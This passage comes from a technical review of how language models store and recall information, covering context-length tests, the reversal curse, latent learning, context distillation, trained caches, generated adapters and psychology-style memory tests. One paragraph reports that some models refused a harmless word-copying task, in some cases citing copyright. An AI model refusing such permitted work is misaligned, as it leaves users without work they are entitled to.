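A request for the sixth riddle about cars repeats the words of the original requests, which helps the model find them. NoLiMa, the set of needle tests on which small Qwen models did poorly, removes this overlap in wording. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and is asked which character has been to Helsinki. To connect the two, it has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki.

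A question like this tests both kinds of recall. The name "Yuki" comes from the context, and the fact that the museum is in Helsinki comes from the weights. According to Chroma, an AI retrieval company, 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions require this sort of outside knowledge. A wrong answer could mean that the model didn't find the sentence or that it didn't know where the museum is. If the model answers the same question correctly with a short text but not with a long one, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

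Chroma made this comparison with its own questions, which varied in how closely they resembled the sentence containing the answer. It tested 18 models with eight text lengths and placed the sentence at 11 positions. In short texts, the better models answered even the less similar questions well. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar questions. The sentence's position made no notable difference, unlike in the older tests that produced a U-shaped curve.

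The attention calculation suggests why. Shared words can give the right position a large enough lead in attention score to outweigh thousands of other positions. A link based only on meaning may give a smaller lead, which is enough in a short text but not in a long one. Chroma didn't examine attention, so this explanation is untested for these models.

Chroma also found that one misleading sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. In one test, the question was what writing advice a college classmate had given, and one misleading sentence gave a professor's advice instead. Claude models more often responded that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both responses count as failures in a simple score, but only the wrong answer shows that another item took the place of the right one.

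Removing the competing text restores much of the lost performance. In another of Chroma's tests, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, using the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Interference in the weights is harder to undo. When new training makes an old fact hard to recall, editing the prompt doesn't remove the new facts from the weights.

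### Repeating 10,000 words

In all the tests so far, the answers are short compared with the text. Chroma's repeated-words experiment comes closer to reciting a long list. Models had to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words exactly. The text was one word repeated, with a different word in one place, such as a single "apples" among thousands of copies of "apple". Chroma used seven such word pairs and scored the output by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it would take to turn it into the original, adjusted for length.

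Accuracy declined with length in every model family. Models were more likely to place the odd word correctly if it was near the beginning. Some models stopped too early, and others repeated the common word until they reached their output limit. Gemini models started to produce unrelated text at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B once stopped copying "golden" and wrote repeatedly about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

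Some failures were refusals rather than memory errors. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the tasks, sometimes citing a risk of reproducing copyrighted text, and GPT-4.1 declined 2.55%. Chroma excluded these cases from the accuracy scores. It also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

This task is easier than reciting a varied list in some ways and harder in others. It requires little information, because the two words, the total length and the position of the odd word determine the whole text. Specifying one position among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, whereas a random list of 10,000 words contains 130,000 bits.

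Keeping track of position is much harder, however. After several copies of "apple", the preceding words match thousands of positions equally well, so an induction head can't find the right one. The model has to count or rely on position information. In a random list, the previous two words almost always identify the position, so a model could fail Chroma's test at 1,000 words and still copy 1,000 different words correctly.

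### From one text in eight to 10,000 words

GPT-6 Astra's eight-needle score and the recital of 10,000 random words differ in almost every respect.

| | Eight-needle test | Reciting 10,000 random words |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context | Up to 1 million | About 20,000, with commas |
| Items to keep apart | 8 texts written for the same request, among many others | 10,000 words |
| Cue for the right item | Its number, such as "sixth" | The words just before it |
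| Length of the answer | One short text | The whole list |

Given the eight-needle result, the list is unlikely to be too long for GPT-6 Astra to read. It is only about 2% as long as the longest contexts in the test. The model can also find a passage among similar ones and copy it with few errors, which requires getting many tokens right in a row. OpenAI sets the model's output limit at 128,000 tokens, which is enough for the whole list. In Chroma's experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit of 8,192 tokens would have made a complete recital impossible.

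Reciting a list is easier than the eight-needle test in one respect. The model doesn't have to count, because each word it writes helps cue the next.

But a high score on one short text doesn't establish that a model can produce 10,000 words without an error. If each word has a probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the probability of a perfect recital is $p^{10{,}000}$:

| Accuracy per word | Probability of a perfect list |
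|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 90% |

So a model could get 9,990 words right on average and still almost never recite the whole list perfectly. It would be hard to distinguish an accuracy of 99.99% per word from 99.999% by testing one short text, even hundreds of times.

Errors in a recital are unlikely to be independent, since each word affects the next. Ravulapalli and Chadha give limits that hold without this assumption. If a task requires $m$ items and the average accuracy per item is $\bar{p}$, then

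$$\max\{0,\; 1 - m(1 - \bar{p})\} \;\le\; P(\text{all correct}) \;\le\; \bar{p}$$

The probability of reciting the whole list correctly can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest word, which is at most the average accuracy. For 10,000 words and an average of 99.9%, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%. It would be close to 99.9% if the model usually recited every word correctly and occasionally got every word wrong.

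The number of words lost to a single mistake could also vary widely. If the model writes one wrong word and then continues from the right place, it loses one word out of 10,000. If it reaches a word that occurs twice and continues from the wrong occurrence, it could skip or repeat thousands of words, even though each word it writes does follow the previous one somewhere in the list.

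## Can a model use information as flexibly from its weights as from its context?

The statement "Plato taught Aristotle" answers both "Whom did Plato teach?", which follows the order of the statement, and "Who taught Aristotle?", which reverses it. A capable model answers both questions if the statement is in its context. If fine-tuning on the statement is the model's only source for the fact, it can learn to answer the first question but usually fails the second.

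| Question | Statement in the context | Fine-tuning on the statement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Aristotle |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Usually wrong |

This example comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). It wouldn't work as a test of a real model, because pretraining texts describe the relationship between Plato and Aristotle in both orders. Experiments therefore use invented people and words.

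### The reversal failure

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

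| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question | Reversed question, statement in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The 50.0 is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking because, in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data.

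The training objective suggests why. If each word is one token, training on "Plato taught Aristotle" reduces

$$-\log P(\text{Plato}) - \log P(\text{taught} \mid \text{Plato}) - \log P(\text{Aristotle} \mid \text{Plato taught})$$

The reversed question depends on the probability of "Plato" given "Aristotle", which no term in the sum contains. Berglund and colleagues call the weight update "myopic" for this reason. When both names are in the context, the model has keys and values for each. The vector at "Aristotle" can also contain information about "Plato", so the model can retrieve either name when a question mentions the other.

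Facts from pretraining are less clear evidence, since the training data may state them in both orders. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity 33% of the time when given the parent. Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in GPT-5.

Training from scratch can produce the same failure as fine-tuning. In an earlier part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on 100,000 invented biographies that all began with the person's name. Even when a question listed all six of a person's attributes, the models almost never produced the first name. Accuracy improved only when the training texts put some attributes before the name.

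Their models had trouble with other uses of stored facts. A model could give a full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, and still fail to give the year alone, because in training the year always followed the month and day. Models that knew nearly all the birth dates also struggled to tell whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. After 10,000 training examples of this task, their accuracy was 76% when they answered directly and 94% when they wrote down the month first, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, by contrast, could tell whether two numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing the sum down.

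### The same facts in context and in training

The prompt in Berglund and colleagues' in-context test contained the relevant statement and three worked examples, so the model had little to search through. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the task harder by putting an entire training set in the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also fine-tuned the model on the same data. To score an answer, they checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than the alternatives.

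The datasets used invented facts and nonsense words so that the model could not answer from its earlier training. Before training on the data, the model scored near chance on the celebrities, comparisons and syllogisms. The largest dataset kept the structure of real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes".

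| Test | Example of an inference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | From a description to the name | Context near perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", so all troff are yomp | Context much better, fine-tuning above chance |
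| Categories: reversals and syllogisms | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | Context better, fine-tuning above chance on reversals |
| Categories: only the parent category known | Everything that follows from belonging to it | Hard for both, with little advantage for context |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than guessing, which would give 25% with four options. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers. The score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a missing link from description to name.

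Fine-tuning did better on the categories because the model could also use other facts to find the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may never have seen "eagles are a type of bird", but "eagles have wings" also associates eagles with birds. The model can then choose the right answer by association, without reversing the statement it learned.

The advantage of context also depends on how well a model handles long or unfamiliar text. A smaller Gemini model, with 8 billion weights, did worse on the category syllogisms when the data was in context than after fine-tuning. The larger model's score with context fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context because longer contexts caused interference.

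Inferring rules from examples is another exception. Niu and colleagues, whose models answered every factual question correctly from context, also tested whether the models could infer from 50 examples what an invented operation does to a number. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, scored 15% with the examples in context and 69% after 20 steps of training on them. The three Qwen models scored 100% with the examples in context and 8% to 80% after training.

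In the hardest task, a model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them depending on the result. All four models did best when they had trained on the examples and also had them in context. The largest scored 60% with context alone, 3% with training alone and 89% with both.

### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can draw an inference while the facts are in its context, developers can save that inference and train on it. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole training set in the context and asked what followed from combining one document with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original data and the new sentences.

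The result was about as good as having the data in context for the celebrities, and better on many of the category tests. The new sentences stated only what the original data already implied, but in the form the questions required. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier used a more mechanical remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

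The extra sentences helped most when each was a separate training example. If they share an example, the model may predict a restated fact from its first mention and learn little from the restatement. Uzunoglu and colleagues' work on long training contexts also suggests this.

This remedy requires developers to anticipate which inferences people will need, and it requires extra computation for every document, including those nobody asks about.

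### Information that is stored but unavailable

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal failure as one case of a wider problem. They argue that transformers, when they have to rely on their weights, are poor at learning things that are useless at the time but useful for a later task. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place.

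Their codebook test separates storing a fact from using it. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 input tokens with other tokens. Some documents defined a codebook, some contained an encoded message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some token pairs out of every encoded message, so these pairs appeared only in definitions.

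After training, the model could recite the definitions, including those pairs. It could also use the pairs to encode a message when the definition was in its context, but it failed when it had to recall the pairs from its weights.

A second test trained the model on 20,000 statements and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The model still scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. So the failure doesn't arise simply because a model hasn't learned that such relations can be reversed.

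Putting the original training document back in the context largely solved both problems. The researchers trained and tested another model with a relevant document and several irrelevant ones in its context, and it did very well on the reversals and codebooks. Adding only irrelevant documents helped little, so extra text alone can't explain the gain. The researchers compare this setup to episodic memory, a person's memory of particular events. But they supplied the right document themselves, and a real system would have to find it.

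A model also has to learn how to use such a document flexibly, and training stores this ability in the weights. When no training document contained both a statement and its reverse, the model got only about 12% of the missing reversals right, even with the relevant document in context.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers can bring facts from its weights into its context without a search system. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about them.

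The model did about as well on syllogisms as one with all the facts in its context. It could recall "gruds are abmes", then "abmes are rony", and combine them. It could also do this with a second set of facts that was not used in the reasoning training. Training on added inferences did not measurably help with those facts, because the inferences covered only the first set.

Reasoning helped much less with strict reversals, where the model can't use other facts to reach the answer. On the invented celebrities, the models still scored well below their accuracy with the facts in context. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned models failed even with 16 attempts per question. Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained the models to output the celebrities' names at random, so a lack of training in producing the names didn't cause the failure.

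In one successful answer, the model got round the problem by reasoning. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through the celebrities one by one, looking for a match. It recalled that one was an architect, another a hoverboard racer and another a novelist. Each step went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. A model could answer "Who taught Aristotle?" in the same way, by listing philosophers and recalling whom each taught.

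This works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls its description correctly. The experiment had 120 names. With millions of candidates, the model would need some other clue to narrow the search.

### One fact or two entries?

Some training methods do teach a model to answer reversed questions correctly. They hide part of a statement and make the model fill it in, so it sometimes has to predict the first name from the second. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two such methods. One uses a model that reads in both directions. The other gives an ordinary left-to-right model a statement with gaps, followed by the complete statement. The table shows the percentage of reversed questions answered correctly.

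| Facts | Model that reads both ways | Left-to-right model with gaps | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column shows that the models learned the reversed direction only if training required them to predict the first name. For "Plato taught Aristotle", that means hiding "Plato" in some of the examples.

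Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined vectors inside the feed-forward layers and found that those for the two directions of a fact were far apart. If a model stored one fact that it could use in either direction, these vectors should be closer together than those for unrelated facts. A simple classifier also detected no consistent difference that marked one statement as the reverse of another. The models seem to store "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle's teacher was Plato" as separate entries.

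The evidence covers only models with up to 4 billion weights, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two directions could still be linked in a more complicated way. Training on added reversals may also create a second entry, but this study didn't examine whether it does.

### Which word came before X?

A model with the list "patience, notion, movie" in its context can be asked which word came after "notion" or which came before it. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested both questions using lists of 10 to 50 letters and digits instead of words. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion weights were always better at giving the next item than the previous one. Copying a list backwards was also harder than copying it forwards.

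A transformer can look up the previous item in a list with almost the same circuit it uses to look up the next one. Only the later head differs. It matches the "notion" in the question with the one in the list and reads the information about "patience" that the previous-token head added there. Veitsman and colleagues call this head an anti-induction head. Disabling such heads impaired backward copying but not forward copying, and disabling induction heads had the opposite effect.

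Their theoretical analysis found the two directions equally learnable, so the difference probably comes from ordinary text, where predicting what follows is more useful. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights largely removed the difference. Unlike the reversal failure, this is a weakness in a skill, so training on some lists improves performance on others.

The closest evidence for a list in the weights comes from other kinds of text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It was better at giving the preceding verse of the Bible, where verses are numbered, so it could recall a verse's number, subtract one and then recall the verse with that number.

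In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can access the middle of a memorised text. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights to memorise short titled passages, then asked it for a sentence by number. It gave the exact sentence 34.5% of the time, mostly when asked for the first sentence. It scored 97.0% with the passage in context, and 98.5% when it first recited the whole passage from its weights.

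The same model could memorise random strings of letters and digits and recite 95% of them exactly. Shuffling the sentences of each passage during training also made individual sentences accessible, but shuffling a word list would destroy its order.

None of these experiments trained a model on a word list and then asked it which word came before another. The table separates measured results from inferences based on them.

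| Task | List in the context | List in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recite it from the start | Measured: near perfect for up to 50 letters and digits | Measured: 95% of random strings exact |
| Name the item after X | Measured: the easier direction | Inferred from book sentences: often possible |
| Name the item before X | Measured: harder, but training on other lists helps | Inferred from reversals and book sentences: close to zero when answering directly |
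| Recite the list, then name the item before X | Not tested in these experiments | Inferred from recited passages: about as good as with the list in context |

The last two rows matter for models that reason, because such a model could recite the list in its reasoning and then look up the previous word in its context. A correct answer would then show that the weights contained the list, but not that the model could recall the previous word directly from them.

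## Can a list be moved from the context into the weights?

A developer can train a model on a text until the model no longer needs that text in its context. This is a strong objection to any sharp distinction between the context and the weights, since either can hold the same words. Some theory even describes reading a context as a temporary change to the weights.

### Reading as a temporary change of weights

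Suppose the attention step at the current token outputs the vector $a$ when the token stands alone and $a'$ when a context precedes it. The feed-forward step then multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$, so the context changes the result from $Wa$ to $Wa'$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that one could get $Wa'$ without the context by adding this matrix to $W$:

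$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a'-a) = Wa'$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row. It has the smallest entries overall of any matrix that would give the right result for this token.

For example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad a'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{so}\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

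The original layer turns $a$ into (2, 0) without the context and (2, 6) with it. The altered layer produces (2, 6) from $a$ alone.

The formula works only if $a$ isn't zero, and this simple version leaves out residual connections. When they are included, a vector that the layer adds to its output must also change. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a similar pair of changes, one to the first weight matrix and one to the biases of the last layer. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a 10-layer transformer that they had trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, not to predict text. The outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

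The equivalence doesn't create a lasting memory, because calculating $\Delta W$ requires $a'$, which depends on the context. The computer also runs the ordinary calculation without ever applying $\Delta W$, so $W$ doesn't change.

Each token also needs its own $\Delta W$. In the example, a token with the attention output (0, 1) gives (0, 3) with either the original or the altered weights, so the altered layer would not reproduce any effect the context should have had on that token. When Mary reads her list again, the change that produces "notion" after "patience" won't produce "movie" after "notion".

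The formula also holds for a transformer with random weights, which can't repeat a list, so the formula can't explain how a trained model remembers one.

A single weight change works for every token when attention omits the exponential function, as in the simplest layers with a fixed-size state. The matrix that such a layer builds from the keys and values is a temporary weight matrix. For ordinary attention, *When Thoughts Become Memory* shows that the cache also acts like a weight change, but the head has to recompute the coefficients of that change for each query.

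Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single fixed weight change that approximates the effect of a context on many tokens. In a one-layer model, the approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens, up to 100, and it also worked for tokens they had left out of the fit. Unlike the exact $\Delta W$, this change could be saved and used after the context is gone.

### Training on the text itself

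Methods for moving a text into a model's weights range from training on each new text to producing the new weights in a single pass.

| Method | What it stores | How long the information lasts | Work for each new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Keys and values for every token | Until the system drops the cache | One reading |
| Fine-tuning on the text | Changes to the weights | Until later training disturbs them | Several passes of training |
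| Context distillation | Changes or additions to the weights | Until later training disturbs them | Writing questions and answers, then training |
| Trained cache | A small set of keys and values | As long as someone keeps the file | About half an hour on eight processors in one test |
| Generated adapter | Small matrices to add to the weights | As long as someone keeps the file | Under a second for short texts, after lengthy training of the generator |

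*When Thoughts Become Memory* compares fine-tuning with leaving the text in context on near-verbatim recall. GPT-2 receives eight tokens from a passage and must predict the next 24. The table shows the range of surprisal, in bits per token, over four passages of each length.

| Passage length | Passage in context | 1 training pass | 4 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 | 2.91–4.46 | 0.23–0.36 |
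| 4,096 tokens | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 | 2.44–2.96 | 0.30–0.39 |

A surprisal of 6 bits corresponds to a probability of 1 in 64, and 0.3 bits to 81%. After one pass over a short passage, the model could therefore recite little of it, in line with Niu and colleagues' results after brief training. After 16 passes, the model recalled more from its weights than from the context. The longer passages didn't fit in GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, so most of the text was missing from the context.

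A model can thus store a text in its weights well enough to continue it from almost any point. But each test gave the model the preceding words as a cue, and recall is often much worse when a question is worded differently from the text, as the reversal experiments showed.

### Training a model to match its own answers

Context distillation aims to preserve the ability to answer questions about a text. One copy of the model answers with the text in its context, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, define the goal as

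$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $c$ is the text, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $\theta_c$ the new ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. A model usually writes the questions, and the training needs many of them, because a single question would teach the second copy little else about the text.

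The choice of questions matters especially for a random word list, because a question about the 12th word contains no information about the 7,000th. The training questions would have to cover every word.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measured how much of the benefit of a context survives its removal:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{\text{score with context} - \text{original score}}$$

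After 50 factual changes, made one after another to a model with 14 billion weights, the paper's best method recovered 88.9% of the accuracy gained from having the facts in context. For example, if the context raised accuracy from 10% to 90%, the model would answer 81% of the questions correctly without it. The model also kept 99.8% of its performance on other tasks. AlphaEdit, an earlier method for editing facts, recovered 22.7% of the gain and kept 96.0% of the performance on other tasks.

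This is much better retention than O'Neill and colleagues found when they taught a model facts in sequence. Zhang and colleagues achieved it by adding new units to the feed-forward layers for each change, freezing the weights added for earlier facts, and training on old questions again. The storage therefore grows with each new text, somewhat as a cache does.

### Trained caches

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) put the information into a cache instead. They started with the keys and values of the first few tokens of a long text, then trained those vectors directly while keeping the model's weights fixed. The trained cache replaces the ordinary one and is much smaller.

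How well a trained cache works depends on the training objective. A cache trained to predict the text itself memorised company reports almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache, but the model did poorly on other kinds of questions. The cache was then trained by context distillation on conversations in which the model wrote questions about sections of the text and answered them. With this training, the model performed as well across several benchmarks as it did with the text in its context, and the cache used 38.6 times less memory on average.

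The memorisation objective may suit a word list better, even though it did worse on general questions. If the 107-fold reduction also applied to the list of 10,000 random words in the small Llama 3, the list's cache would shrink from 1.3 gigabytes to about 12 megabytes, still around 750 times the information in the list. The reduction might be smaller, however, because a random list is less predictable than a company report.

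Trained caches can also cover texts that don't fit in the context. Eyuboglu and colleagues made one from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model with a window of 128,000 tokens. With the cache, the model's translations scored 11 points higher on a measure of matching characters than with only the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context.

A trained cache takes the place of the context, but gradient descent produces it, as it does the weights. Unlike an ordinary cache, it can't be rebuilt just by running the text through the model again, and its vectors needn't match those of any real text.

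### Adapters from a single reading

The methods so far require training for each text. Doc-to-LoRA avoids this with a hypernetwork, a separate network that reads a text once and outputs an adapter for the main model. The adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. This product has a low rank, like the temporary change in the theory, but it is the same for every question.

Charakorn and colleagues first tested the method on a random four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. They trained the hypernetwork on texts of 32 to 256 tokens. The main model could read only 8,000 tokens in its context, but with the adapter it almost always gave the correct number for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, with none of the text in context. The hypernetwork split each long text into pieces and produced part of the adapter from each one, so longer texts produced larger adapters.

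A random four-digit number contains 13.3 bits, about as much as one word of the random list. The test shows that an adapter can store one arbitrary item exactly, but not that it can store 10,000, because the hypernetwork had learned to extract a single number and could ignore everything else.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score the main model got with the passage in context. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Doc-to-LoRA with their own generator, CLIK. They first retrained both on the same general text for a model with 4 billion weights. The table shows F1 scores, which reward answers that contain the right words and penalise extra ones.

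| Questions | No text | Text in context | Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | CLIK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 71.1 | 29.6 | 46.3 |
| ROPES (applying background knowledge) | 35.6 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 49.4 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 20.7 | 65.2 | 15.3 | 28.7 |
| Average of six sets | 16.8 | 50.4 | 13.6 | 30.0 |

Doc-to-LoRA scored lower partly because its answers were long-winded. On SQuAD, its answers included 79% of the right words, close to CLIK's 82%, but with many more unnecessary ones. The original version had also been trained on SQuAD questions, unlike the retrained one.

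By the measure from *Cortex*, CLIK recovered 56% of the context's benefit on SQuAD but only 18% on HotpotQA. The adapter therefore loses much of the benefit of having the text in context, especially when an answer depends on several facts.

### Edited and invented facts

A model may answer some of these questions from its original weights, so Zhong and colleagues ran controls in which the answer had to come from the passage. In one, they made two copies of a passage that differed in a single invented value, generated an adapter from each and asked the same question. In another, the passages described things that don't exist. In a third, the passages contradicted well-known facts, for example by giving a famous landmark a different location.

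| Result, in per cent | No text | Text in context | CLIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer for both copies | 0.0 | 88.6 | 56.3 |
| Right answer about invented things | 1.3 | 91.4 | 67.4 |
| Contradicted fact: answer from the passage | 0.0 | 84.7 | 56.1 |
| Contradicted fact: answer from the original weights | 100.0 | 11.9 | 32.4 |

These results are good evidence that the adapter holds specific information from the passage. When two copies of the passage differed in one value, the model gave the value from the wrong copy only 0.5% of the time. But the model recalled a fact less reliably from the adapter than from the context, and more often answered from its older knowledge instead.

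The adapter was also harder to extend than a cache. When Zhong and colleagues updated an adapter using only its previous version and the latest exchange, the average SQuAD score over five questions fell from 46.3 to 25.2. They hadn't trained the generator for such updates, so the drop may be fixable.

A stronger argument for adapters is that they take less memory. For a text of 2,048 tokens, CLIK's adapter takes 40.5 mebibytes, compared with 288 for the cache. Generating the adapter takes 427 milliseconds, compared with 182 to read the text normally, but the system can then reuse the adapter for any number of questions. Training the generator took about 39,000 hours of processor time.

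An adapter can also affect unrelated text. With CLIK, the model kept 96.4% of its accuracy on general questions unrelated to the passage. Li (2026) found much worse side effects in *User as Engram*, where training adapters on facts about 20 invented users more than tripled the model's average error on unrelated text. Li's model had only 1.2 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models showed less visible harm.

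Li avoided these side effects with a different kind of model, which looks up recent tokens in a large table. Writing the facts into a few rows of this table barely changed the error on other text, because the model reads those rows only when the matching words appear. This form of permanent storage requires a model that has such a table from the start.

### Measuring both stores in bits

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (October 2026) measures the context and the weights in the same unit. Both count for as many bits as they remove from the model's surprisal at the right answer. On average,

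$$\text{bits saved} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Information stored is what can be learned about the answer from the cache or the new weights. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what kind of answer to expect. Decoding loss is the information the model fails to turn into a good prediction.

Suppose a model has to name a word from the random list. At first it gives each candidate a probability of 1 in 65,536, which is 16 bits of surprisal. Learning that the answer is one of 8,192 words reduces this to 13 bits, so the prior repair is 3 bits. A complete record of the list supplies the other 13 bits. If the model then gives the right word a probability of one half, the decoding loss is 1 bit, and surprisal has fallen by 13 + 3 − 1 = 15 bits in total.

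This explains how fine-tuning could beat the context on GPT-2's short passages. The cache held the whole passage, so a perfect reader would have needed almost no bits to predict the next tokens. The 0.62 to 1.92 bits that GPT-2 still needed were decoding loss. Fine-tuning for 16 passes added no information, but it made the existing information easier for GPT-2 to use. With the longer passages, fine-tuning also supplied text that the context had lost.

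The same approach sets a minimum size for any replacement of the context. In one test, GPT-2 read a table of four entries, each with one of eight possible words, so the table held 12 bits. Its answers reflected 5.14 of those bits. An adapter, a trained cache or any other fixed replacement would have to store at least 5.14 bits about the table to reproduce those answers exactly. For a model to recite any random list of 10,000 words without error, the replacement would have to store all 130,000 bits of the list.

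The result depends on which questions a researcher asks. A list in the weights and a list in the context could save the same number of bits when the model recites the list forwards, but very different numbers when someone asks which word came before "notion". The measure also doesn't include how long the information lasts, so the two stores can score the same even if one disappears when the session ends.

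### Which differences remain

These results show that a word list, an invented fact or a textbook can be in either the context or the weights, and that a model can use it from either, so the kind of information does not distinguish the two. They still differ in where the information is, how long it stays there and how much work it takes to put it there. The temporary weight change in Dherin and colleagues' theory disappears with the context, whereas a fine-tuned GPT-2 can continue a passage that is no longer in its context.

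Trained caches and adapters fall between context and weights. The working rules in *Memory in Large Language Models* would count an adapter as weights and a trained cache as context, even if both came from the same training on the same text and an operator can unload either. It is more informative to report whether the text is in the context, which extra files the system has loaded and whether the original weights have changed than to choose a label.

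Direct training, which Zhu and colleagues used for their random strings, is the best-supported way to move a random list into the weights word for word. An adapter of CLIK's size takes up about 340 million bits, roughly 2,600 times the information in 10,000 random words, so space is unlikely to be the obstacle. The harder problem is writing all the words into the adapter correctly from one reading, and the closest test so far involved a single four-digit number.

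## What do memory tests taken from psychology measure in a language model?

Psychologists use word lists to test whether a person can learn something new and whether they can hold it in mind for a few seconds. Researchers now give language models similar tests, often under the same names. Most of these tests measure only a model's retention in context, because the list is still in the context window when the model answers.

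### Why a delay matters in people

*Practice Effects on Story Memory and List Learning Tests* describes a clinical test that begins with a list of 12 words, read aloud three times. After each reading, the person recalls as many words as possible, for an immediate score of up to 36. The person then hears and recalls a second list before trying to recall the first one again. About 12 minutes later, they try to recall the first list once more, for a delayed score of up to 12. The test ends with yes-or-no questions about which words were on the list.

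People can do well immediately after hearing a list by silently repeating it or holding on to the last few words. Solving arithmetic problems before recall interrupts this. *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* used 30 seconds of arithmetic to add a delay and minimise rehearsal, and *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* used 20 seconds to weaken the advantage of the last words. If a person still recalls a word afterwards, they have probably stored it in a more lasting form.

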